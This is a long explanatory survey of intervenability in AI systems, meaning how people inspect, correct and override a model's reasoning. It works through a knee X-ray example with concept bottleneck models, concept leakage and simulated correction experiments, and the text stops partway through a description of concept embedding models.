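# Intervenability in AI systems: how people inspect, correct and override a model's reasoning through concepts, rules and stored knowledge

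## What it means for people to be able to intervene in a learned system

Intervenability is the degree to which people can see the intermediate facts, rules or steps behind a system's output, change them, and get an output that changes as it should. Data-protection specialists were using the word by 2011 for people's control over their personal data, and designers of automated machines such as self-parking cars took up a related idea a few years later. AI researchers now apply the term to systems that learn from examples. Intervenability is harder to achieve in these systems because training usually leaves no intermediate steps that a person could read or correct.

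A radiologist might use a model that reads X-rays to help her grade knee osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease. On one X-ray, she sees a bone spur, a bony outgrowth at the edge of the joint, that the model has missed. The model gives an only slightly better than even chance of severe arthritis. She could ignore the model or replace its grade with her own. She might also want to enter the one fact she is sure of, that there is a spur, and see what grade the model then gives. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) uses this scene to motivate a design that lets her do so.

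### The knee X-ray, step by step

Most models that read images are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the last layer gives the right answers on a large set of examples. Training doesn't require any single activation to represent something a radiologist has a word for, such as a spur. The network computes a grade from the pixels, and the radiologist has no place to enter that she sees a spur.

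Koh and colleagues route the whole computation through a layer of concepts. A concept is a named property that people understand, such as "bone spur", to which the model assigns a value. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the grade, and training pushes each unit in that layer to match one labelled concept. The model is called a concept bottleneck model because the image can influence the grade only through this layer. Its second part, the label predictor, turns the concept values into the final output. The paper's knee model has ten concepts, including joint space narrowing and calcification, and its label predictor is itself a small network. A toy version with two concepts and invented weights is enough to show how an edit affects the output.

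Suppose that the label predictor computes

score = −2 + 3 × spur + 2 × narrowing

and converts the score into a probability of severe arthritis with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For this X-ray the concept layer gives 0.2 for spur and 0.9 for narrowing. The score is −2 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 0.4, and the probability comes out at about 0.60. The radiologist now sets spur to 1. The system keeps its own value for narrowing and recomputes: −2 + 3 + 1.8 = 2.8, or about 0.94. That is an intervention, a person's change to something inside the system, after which the system recomputes its output. Had she decided instead that the faint trace of a spur was an artifact on the film, she would have set the value to 0 and got about 0.45.

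The formula also contains a rule, in the loose sense of a stated way to get from some values to others. The rule is, in effect, "a spur counts for three points, narrowing for two". In other systems, rules are written as logic, such as "if there is a spur and the joint space is narrow, the grade is at least moderate". A person can edit either kind.

Her edit changes the model's value for the spur but does not change the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate this distinction with swelling. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Making a knee swell would then have no effect on the arthritis, but correcting the model's mistaken value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

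Whether the radiologist's edit changes the grade depends on the model, and models that respond differently could show her the same slider. A multitask network predicts the concepts on one branch and the grade on another, so setting "spur" to 1 does not change the grade. Other designs feed the label predictor both the concepts and the image. Her edit then has some effect, but the predictor still gets information about the same patch of bone from the image. Even with a strict bottleneck, the unit labelled "spur" has to track spurs, and Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results where a model predicts its concepts poorly.

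### Inspecting, correcting, overriding

The radiologist inspects the model's reasoning when she reads "spur: 0.2", corrects it when she changes the 0.2 to 1, and overrides the output when she replaces the 0.60 with "severe". Here a correction and an override may well lead to the same grade, so it is fair to ask why a concept layer is worth building.

Overriding the grade takes more knowledge than correcting a finding, because she must weigh all the findings herself to know the right grade, whereas a correction requires only the finding she saw. An override also leaves the 0.2 unchanged, so a written report or referral rule that uses the same value will still be wrong. But an override works on any system and always yields the answer the person chose. A correction can be accurate and still leave the grade wrong, for instance because the label predictor gives spurs too little weight.

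A system can also allow inspection without correction, or correction without inspection. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface between people and machines as two channels, one carrying explanation to the user and one carrying guidance to the system. Its example of an imbalance between them is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. A user can give AlphaProof a new lemma, an intermediate result to build on, but it cannot explain why it proposes a lemma of its own. The multitask network has the opposite limitation, since the radiologist can read its concepts but cannot use them to steer it.

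Corrections also differ in how many cases they affect. Setting spur to 1 is a single-case correction that affects only one X-ray. Raising the weight on spurs from 3 to 4 is a lasting correction, but in the toy model it does little for the case that prompted it. With spur still at 0.2, this patient's probability rises only from 0.60 to about 0.65, while the grade of every later patient with any trace of a spur also shifts. *From Interaction to Intervention* (Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, 2018) describes a parallel from Facebook, whose users could hide a single advertisement or change the profile the company used to choose all their advertisements.

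People can edit a system in five main places. The knee example can illustrate all five if we imagine versions of the system with a searchable memory or a language model that writes out its reasoning.

| Where the edit goes | What the radiologist might do | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value | Set "bone spur" from 0.2 to 1 | This X-ray |
| Rule or weight | Make a spur count for four points, not three | Every later X-ray |
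| Stored fact | Correct the date of an earlier knee operation in the system's memory | Every later output that draws on the entry |
| Written step | Strike out "no spur visible" and have the model continue from the corrected line | This X-ray |
| Training signal | Mark that the model relied on a metal marker at the edge of the film, and have engineers retrain it | Every later X-ray, to a degree that is hard to foresee |

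People read and edit a model's reasoning through what researchers call a symbolic interface, which is made up of named concepts, rules, stored facts and written steps. Much of the work on intervenability comes from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules that take part in learning or inference. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes that users query a large network in a logical language and impose particular behaviour on it. The interface can also use less formal representations. Chiatti and colleagues describe a spectrum that starts with raw activations, which offer people little to inspect or change, and runs through graphs and natural language to formal languages. Formal languages have unambiguous meaning, but people often have to write the representations by hand.

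Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that people and AI systems need symbols as a common language, and build on an earlier proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues for creating one. Designers first draw up a vocabulary of concepts for the task, then tie each concept to something the model can compute, and finally extend the vocabulary as users give feedback. The last stage matters because a person can correct only what has a name in the interface. For example, a radiologist who spots calcification cannot record it in a model whose only concepts are "spur" and "narrowing".

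### From data protection to machine learning

Intervenability was at first a data protection goal that had little to do with reasoning. Rost and Bock (2011), in *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, proposed six elementary goals for data protection. Hansen (2015), in *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, lists them as the three classical goals of IT security (confidentiality, integrity, availability) plus unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. In Herrmann and colleagues' summary of Rost and Bock, intervenability covered a person's right to withdraw consent, object to the result of an automated decision or request the deletion of data.

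Hansen, then deputy privacy commissioner of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, defined it more broadly, as the property that intervention is possible in all ongoing or planned processing that affects privacy. The people the data describe, the organisation that processes the data or a supervisory authority can intervene. Hansen's techniques include help desks, stop buttons and the manual override of automated decisions. Such controls can meet resistance because of liability. In one of Hansen's cases, the installers of sensors and cameras that detect falls in homes did not allow residents to switch the devices off for this reason. A temporary off switch would have given residents some privacy and moved liability away from the installers.

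A second source of the idea is the design of machines. In 1992 Herrmann, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, wrote about "intervening use" of interactive software, meaning use in ways its designers had not planned. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) applied the idea to automation, defining an intervention as something a user does to divert a running automated system from its preset behaviour. In their example, a driver parking by hand assesses and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds, while the driver of an autonomous car gets out and leaves it to find a space. Nobody wants to control every device in a house or factory as closely as a driver parking by hand, and Schmidt and Herrmann argue that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours in case it fails. They want systems that run unattended but can still take an exceptional instruction at once,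 with visible options and effects that are easy to reverse.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025), a book chapter released as a preprint in July 2026, extends this from cars and heating systems to AI that decides individual cases, such as insurance claims or suspected fraud. Much of the chapter distinguishes intervention from similar actions. An emergency stop ends the process, and people hesitate to use it because restarting can be slow and costly. A workaround changes the procedures around the machine but leaves the machine as it is. Reconfiguration changes the system permanently. An intervention, in Herrmann's sense, is temporary. The system stays active in the background and takes over again after a set time or event.

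A truck's brake assistant may brake when a car joins the motorway close in front, even if the driver does not want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions and then forget to switch it back on, which raises the risk of a serious collision. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it was active again. Herrmann also gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. If the knob affects only one cup, the next person finds the machine as expected, but if it alters the preset amount, somebody has reconfigured a shared machine without telling anyone. If nearly everyone turns the knob, there is good reason to change the preset, and Herrmann wants systems to record interventions so that people can spot such patterns.

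Herrmann also ranks interventions by the mental effort they take, above all the planning:

1. Pause the system or reject its decision, and let it resume later, as when a driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed.
2. Take over by hand for a while, or change the decision in the current case.
3. Change data, thresholds or rules for the current case, so that the system itself reaches a different result.
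4. Make such a change as an experiment. A plant operator might raise the threshold for a pump alarm to learn whether the alarm was warranted.
5. Change parameters or rules for a coming period or a type of future case, such as orders from a supplier whose warranties are out of date.
6. Change several linked processes or cases at once, with an eye to side effects.

The radiologist's override is at level 2 and her spur correction at level 3. Herrmann ranks the correction higher because a person who changes data has to anticipate what the change will do. This order seems doubtful for a specialist who is certain of what she saw but less certain how much it should count, since she may find the correction easier. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not measure anyone's effort.

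Most recently, *A Comprehensive Review of Neuro-symbolic AI for Robustness, Uncertainty Quantification, and Intervenability* (Acharya and Song, 2026), a survey that appeared online in December 2025, applied the term to the assessment of learned models. It made intervenability one of three dimensions of trustworthy neurosymbolic AI, along with reliability under noise and unfamiliar conditions and usable estimates of the system's own uncertainty. Acharya's summary of the survey describes intervenability as whether humans can inspect, correct, steer or constrain a model through concepts, rules, explanations or symbolic interfaces.

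That is wider than Herrmann's usage because the survey's summary groups concept correction with rule injection, and a new rule may stay in force indefinitely, which Herrmann would call reconfiguration. The wider usage suits learned models, where the same interface often offers both kinds of edit. Herrmann's worry about the shared coffee machine still applies, because a radiologist who changes a weight also changes her colleagues' grades, and they may not know she did.

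### Input that a decision needs, and input that can only correct it

Systems differ in how much a person can change and in whether they wait for that person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the second difference to define two often misused terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, which Baum and Laux call a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, modify or override it, which is called a switch. For example, a radiologist is a gate if hospital software holds every grade until she signs, however little attention she gives it. She is a switch if the software files the grade at once and lets her reopen it.

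An older scale of automation has one level where the computer acts if the human approves, and puts next to it a level where the computer acts unless the human objects in time. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role changes in kind between the two. Their distinction does not depend on whether the person has access to the reasoning. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory may only be able to accept or reject, while someone on the loop may be able to edit the full list of concepts. A person who clicks "approve" on everything provides no meaningful oversight, and Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person who is able to intervene may protect people better. This bears on how to interpret the legal duties of human oversight.

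They also sort corrective roles by timing. Synchronous correction happens before an output takes effect, asynchronous correction follows a review of past outputs, and anticipatory correction sets limits in advance on what the system may do. Only synchronous correction can change the decision at hand, while the other two change how later decisions are made. Correcting a single grade therefore requires someone to step in before it takes effect, whereas lasting corrections can wait for the weekly audit.

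Baum and Laux see a problem when the same person helps to run a process and checks it, because familiarity with the system can erode the distance needed for checking. They describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that the clinician has adopted its way of assessing risk. The same could happen to a radiologist who always reads "spur: 0.2" before she looks at the film. As a modest precaution, Herrmann mentions having employees consider their own decision before they see the system's.

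### Four kinds of evidence

Theoretical work uses assumptions about the model and the data to derive when an edit will have the effect the person intended. One line of this work measures intervenability as the average reduction in prediction error that edits cause. Theoretical results can rule out designs and explain odd failures, but someone has to check whether a real model meets the assumptions.

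Most measurements come from simulated corrections, in which the dataset's own labels supply the corrected values. Koh and colleagues tested their knee model this way. This isolates how the model responds to a true correction, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times with little effort. But it doesn't measure whether a radiologist would notice the missing spur, judge it correctly and have time to enter it. The measured gains are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what a clinic would see.

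Experiments with human participants include those steps, and there is reason to expect worse results from them. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experimental results, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. The analysis covers human–AI teams in general and does not measure how well people do when they can edit a model's concepts, but it does show that involving a person does not guarantee a benefit.

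Deployed systems and case reports can show whether people use the controls, how much of a burden this is, and what happens in situations that experimenters did not anticipate. These situations are especially important for studying interventions because, as Herrmann notes, people intervene to deal with problems that arise only in exceptional cases and cannot be systematically reproduced in a laboratory. Herrmann also notes that there are so far only single features to study, such as the party button on a heating system, and no complete intervention interface. However, field reports seldom compare the same system with and without the controls.

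## Theory: when an edit does what the person meant

When the radiologist entered the missing spur, the toy model's probability of severe arthritis rose from 0.60 to 0.94. That makes the prediction better if the arthritis is severe and worse if it isn't. One patient is poor evidence about a model that will grade thousands of knees, so *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) defines intervenability as an average over many cases and many possible edits.

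### The formal measure

The definition relies on a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. It subtracts the loss after an edit from the loss before it:

intervenability = E [ L(f(x), y) − L(g(c′), y) ]

Here x is the input, y the true label and f(x) the model's ordinary output. The label predictor is g, and g(c′) is its output after someone replaces the predicted concept values with c′. E is the average over cases drawn from the data and edits drawn from a distribution π. A positive result means edits reduce error on average.

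Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. One edit raises this probability from 0.30 to 0.80, so the loss falls from 1.204 to 0.223, a gain of 0.981. Another edit, on a different case, lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70, so the loss rises by 0.251. The mean gain is (0.981 − 0.251) / 2 = 0.365, so the model gets a positive score even though one of the two edits lowered the probability of the true class.

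The score also depends heavily on π. In the test that Koh and colleagues used, π picks some concepts at random and sets them to their true values. Laguna and colleagues allow other strategies, in which the edits may depend on the input, the model's predictions, the true concepts or even the true label. An editor who knew the label could enter false concept values that produce it, and the score would still rise. The score depends on the starting error too. A model whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 scores higher than one whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.1, though the second model is better both before and after the edit.

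The formula does not represent who makes the edits, how much time and effort they take, or whether the person understood their effect. Laguna and colleagues note that human edits can replace samples from π in a study with people. The score would then include people's mistakes, but not the time they spent. A radiologist might enter a spur, expect a moderate grade and get a severe one. If "severe" is right, the score rises even though the system did not do what she expected.

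### What has to be true of the model

An edit can be expected to work as intended if the model meets three conditions:

1. **Strict bottleneck.** The output depends on the input only through the concepts.
2. **Complete concepts.** Once the true concepts are known, the image adds nothing further about the label. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
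3. **Named meaning.** Each value stands for what its name says, and for nothing else.

Designers rarely check for completeness. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that it is an implicit assumption of concept bottleneck models. To check named meaning, Koh and colleagues suggest measuring how accurately the model predicts concepts on images it was not trained on. They add that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the test images are skewed.

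None of the conditions requires a concept to cause the label. Swelling needs only to be evidence of arthritis, because an edit changes the model's value for swelling and not the patient. The radiologist can ask which grade fits a swollen knee, but she cannot set swelling to 0 to find out what an anti-inflammatory drug would do, because the model would return the grade of a knee that never swelled.

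### How a true correction can make the output worse

A model can violate the condition of named meaning and still classify every concept correctly. The usual cause is leakage, where concept values carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names mean. Leakage arises most easily when concept values are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the knee model has only one concept, "spur", while the true grade also depends on calcification. Its developers train the concept layer and the label predictor together, on one objective that adds up the errors in both. Calcification is visible in the image and helps to predict the grade, but it can reach the label predictor only through the spur value. A spur value of 0.4 for a knee without a spur costs little more concept error than a value of 0.1, and the difference between them can carry the missing fact. Training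 may then arrive at four levels:

| | No calcification | Calcification |
|---|---|---|
| No spur | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spur | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Rounding these values at 0.5 always gives the correct answer for the spur, so measured concept accuracy would be perfect. Suppose the label predictor computes score = −2 + 6 × spur and converts the score to a probability as before. A patient with calcification, no spur and severe arthritis gets a spur value of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. The radiologist, rightly sure that there is no spur, changes the value to 0, which lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Her edit was correct, but it removed the predictor's only information about the calcification, and the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.51 to 2.13.

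*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

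Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage by comparing a concept's predicted values with its true ones. In concepts-task leakage, the predicted values have more mutual information with the label than the true values do, and in interconcept leakage, they have more with another concept. They illustrate both with a label that is positive when either of two concepts is present. With weak concept supervision, the predicted values for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept itself, and they also predicted the second concept well.

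Researchers first suspected joint training of causing leakage, in which concept values encode more than the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that this happens, and proposed training the concept layer without reference to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that this does not stop leakage. They trained a concept layer to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were then always absent, so their true values were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor that received the soft values got 69% right, where guessing gives 50%. A soft value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, so a digit that looks a little like a four gets a different value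 from one that looks nothing like it. The predictor can use these differences to sort the digits.

The problem is worse when concepts are missing. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They scored models by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, about the most that two facts allow. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried the third fact. Adding an unlabelled unit to the concept layer did not reliably capture that fact.

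An obvious remedy is to round concept values to 0 or 1 before they reach the label predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on data designed so that the concepts carried no information about the label, and accuracy fell from a high level to near 0.5, as it should. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), Havasi and colleagues also used rounded values in 2022 and added a version that models the dependencies between concepts.

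It is less clear whether rounding removes all leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that, by definition, no leakage remains if developers also train the two parts independently. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* cites evidence that rounded values still leak, though less, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture a good deal about the data. One possible source of leakage is the concept layer's errors. If it wrongly reports spurs mainly in calcified knees, its rounded values still contain some information about calcification, but a label predictor trained only on true concept values would not have learned to use it.

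Leakage also affects what the label predictor receives when a person enters a 1 for a concept. Many models pass the label predictor a raw score, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. Almudévar and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to replace a 1 with the 95th percentile of the scores the model produces for that concept, and a 0 with the 5th percentile. In the toy table, the highest spur values belong to calcified knees. A radiologist who correctly marked a spur as present in a patient without calcification would therefore also pass the label predictor evidence of calcification.

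### Forcing the extra information out

The remedies of 2025 and 2026 apply the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory that a representation should keep what is relevant to a target and discard the rest. Almudévar and colleagues use the concept as the target. They add a term to the training objective that pulls each internal value towards a fixed number, such as +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the toy model, this would pull the 0.1 and the 0.4 to the same number, and the calcification signal would disappear.

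Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. On one image dataset, where the task was to name an object's shape, an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about hidden task-relevant properties beyond what the concepts explained, and the strictest version of the new model removed none. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the named concepts contain little information about shape. On bird photographs, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, and some leakage remained. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy is not a defect here because it shows that predictions rely less on unnamed information. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the concepts can support, but a clinic choosing a model would have to weigh the lost accuracy against cleaner edits.

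Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report no such trade-off on bird images. Their method penalises the information that concept values carry about the image while preserving the information those values carry about the label. For a jointly trained model with soft values, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and a standard leakage score fell from 4.69 to about 2. When they removed the most predictive half of the concepts, leakage rose to about 13 even with the penalty, compared with 16 without it.

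The disagreement may arise because the two objectives treat calcification differently. Calcification helps to predict the grade, so an objective that preserves information about the label would tend to keep it, while Almudévar and colleagues' term removes it because it is not about spurs. Galliamov and colleagues also found that their plain concept bottleneck models carried less information about the image than the penalised ones, the reverse of what the penalty should produce. They suggest that the plain models discard useful signal along with the noise. If so, the improvement does not come simply from carrying less information about the image.

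### Should some leakage stay?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the field should control leakage and stop trying to eliminate it. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones a task will need, so most real concept lists are incomplete. A model with perfectly clean concepts then cannot use what the list omits, however plainly the image shows it. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that practical models need some leakage, and calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into an editable part C̄ᵢ and a remainder Rᵢ, and the conditions are:

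- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together hold everything about the label that the image shows and the concepts omit.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept contributes to the label sits in the part that an edit changes. The subscript −i stands for all the other concepts, and Ĉ for the model's representations of them.

For the knee model, this would mean a separate slot for calcification that a spur edit doesn't change. Because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a spare unit does not take on this role by itself, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term, the label loss when all concepts have their true values. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this term gives sufficiency. The paper offers only a hypothesis for localization, which is that neural networks tend towards simple solutions and that keeping each concept in its own place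 is simpler than encoding it twice.

The main demonstration uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, while two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. On this evidence, the leaky model relied on much the same concepts as the non-leaky one.

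Critics object that leakage prevents users from reconstructing a model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with incomplete concepts has this problem, whether or not it leaks.

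## Simulated corrections of concept bottleneck models

Simulated corrections use a dataset's own labels instead of a radiologist's corrections. In the standard test, a program runs the model on images it did not see in training and replaces the predicted concept values with the recorded ones, one after another. Accuracy is measured after each replacement and plotted against the number of corrections. The curve starts at the model's accuracy without corrections and ends at the label predictor's accuracy when all the concepts are correct.

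Much of the evidence comes from one collection of bird photographs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found this collection in 72 of them and the knee X-rays in six.

### The first experiments

Koh and colleagues ran the test on both datasets in 2020. The X-ray dataset has 36,369 single-knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, which describe bone spurs, hardened bone and joint space narrowing at different places in the knee. (The paper's main text also lists calcification, but according to the appendix the researchers dropped it because at least 95% of the training X-rays showed none.) The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the model predicts the species from 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "black wing".

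They compared three ways of training the two parts of the model:

- **Independent.** The concept layer learns concepts from images. Separately, the label predictor learns labels from the recorded concept values. The two parts first work together when training is over.
- **Sequential.** The concept layer learns first. The label predictor then learns from that layer's predictions, mistakes included.
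- **Joint.** Both parts learn at once by minimising label error + λ × concept error. A very large λ amounts to sequential training, and a λ near zero gives a standard network that ignores the concepts.

The errors below are from before any correction. Knee errors are root mean square errors in grades, and bird errors are the share of photographs that the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Training | Knee error | Bird error |
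|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the knee data. On the bird data, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than the standard network's with joint training and 6.5 to 7 points lower with the other two training schemes.

Correcting two concepts lowered the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues used a separate set of images to find which corrections helped most, then corrected concepts in that order for every patient. For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, because a person looking at a wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. They chose which groups to correct at random, and accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several.

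Independent training gave the lowest error of the three schemes when all ten knee concepts were corrected, although its error was slightly higher than the others' before correction. This is because the label predictor in sequential and joint training learns from predicted concept values, which contain the concept layer's typical mistakes, so its training rarely includes a fully correct set. In independent training it learns only from recorded values, which are the values used as corrections in the test. A developer who expects users to correct many concepts therefore has a reason to choose independent training and accept slightly lower accuracy when nothing is corrected.

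When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, entering the true concept values slightly increased its error. When they replaced the small network that predicted the knee label with a plain weighted sum, corrections helped less, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. They could not explain this. The result is awkward because a weighted sum is the kind of label predictor that people can most easily read. Developers therefore have to test how well a model responds to corrections, because they cannot infer it from the model's accuracy on concepts and labels.

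### Choosing which concept to ask about

A radiologist would not check every concept on every image, so the order of corrections matters. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares three orders on the same models. One model identified bird species with about 70% accuracy on its own. Five corrections in random order raised its accuracy to 76.1%, while always correcting the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5 raised it to 87.9%. Park takes this rule from Shin and colleagues (2023).

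The most uncertain concept may have little bearing on the label, so Park's third order picks the concept whose true value should most reduce uncertainty about the label. It did slightly worse than Shin's rule on the birds, at 84.4%, but better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. There it reached 78.7% after five corrections, against 71.4% when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. Random order gave 67.4%, below the model's accuracy of about 71% with no corrections.

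People's time also has a price, and some questions need a more expensive person than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept a score and ask about the one that scores highest:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept value, which is highest when that value is 0.5. Influence is how far the probability of the currently predicted label is expected to move once the true concept value is known. The researchers rescale the terms to a common range and tune the weights α, β and γ on a separate set of images.

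The toy knee model assigns a probability of 0.2 to spur, 0.9 to narrowing and 0.60 to severe arthritis. Entropy is 0.50 for spur and 0.33 for narrowing. If the radiologist answers the spur question, "yes" has probability 0.2 and would raise the probability of severe arthritis to 0.94, while "no" has probability 0.8 and would lower it to 0.45. The weighted average is 0.55, so the influence of spur is the difference from 0.60, or 0.05. The same calculation for narrowing gives 0.002. If both questions take equal effort to answer, the system should ask about the spur.

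The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The two possible answers about the spur lead to very different grades, but the influence is only 0.05. The formula averages the outcomes before comparing them with the current value, so increases and decreases partly cancel. Averaging the size of each change would avoid this.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the score on datasets of birds, knees and chest X-rays. For the chest X-rays, they consulted medical experts and rated the effort of labeling each concept as 1, 3 or 10. Almost anyone can spot a fracture or a support device, for example, but identifying an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician. On all three datasets, the score beat both random order and the best fixed order they could find. The size of the gain is less clear. With five questions, the abstract reports an advantage of 5 to 10% over competitive methods, while the results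 section reports 20 to 25% over any fixed order. A comparison policy that looked up the true label before choosing each question did noticeably better than the score, so there is room for improvement.

Others have built the choice into the model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) simulate sequences of corrections during training, so the model and its policy for asking questions are trained together. Steinmann and colleagues store past corrections in a memory and reapply them to similar cases without retraining the model. Pugnana and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the person is always right. Their model learns to hand a concept to a person only when the person is more likely to get it right.

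Asking a person to verify more concepts can also waste effort. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which a model checks images of completed Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts are the rows, columns and blocks, and a board is valid only if all 27 are. The model must be right on 99% of the boards it decides by itself, and it passes the rest to a person, who verifies some of the concepts. The researchers calculate the work saved by subtracting this effort from the share of boards that the model decides. An ordinary concept bottleneck model saved 79.8% of the work with no help and 81.9% when a person verified up to three concepts on each board it passed on. When the person verified all 27, the saving fell to 74.5%. The differences for this model are within the margin of error, but a drop is easy to explain. The person's effort was wasted on many boards with only a few broken rules, because these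 stayed undecided even after full verification.

### Spreading one correction to other concepts

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, telling the model that a bird has a black crown does not change its estimate for a black throat, so the user has to enter both, even though they usually occur together. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimate how the concepts' raw scores vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the model uses these estimates to adjust the others.

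Park's model does this with latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts that the model finds for itself. Each image belongs to each class with some probability. After a correction, the model reweights the classes by Bayes' rule:

new weight of class k = πₖLₖ / Σ πⱼLⱼ

Here πₖ is the old weight of class k, Lₖ is the probability of the user's answer in that class, and the sum runs over all classes. In an invented example, there are two equally likely classes. The probability of a black crown is 0.9 in the first class and 0.2 in the second, and the probability of a black throat is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The model starts with a probability of 0.50 for a black throat. When the user confirms a black crown, the weight of the first class rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82, and the probability of a black throat rises to about 0.75.

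After five corrections, starting with the most uncertain concepts, Park's model identified 96.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for an ordinary model with yes-or-no concepts. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy averaged over the whole curve was 84.5% for Park's model, 83.0% for the stochastic model and 81.9% for the ordinary one. Part of the difference may come from the bird labels. All birds of a species have the same recorded concepts, so the dataset has at most 200 concept patterns, and training for Park's model begins by sorting these patterns into up to 200 latent classes. A few corrections can then nearly determine the whole pattern.

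Concept embedding models take a different route. They represent each concept by two lists of numbers computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass on a mixture:

p × present + (1 − p) × absent

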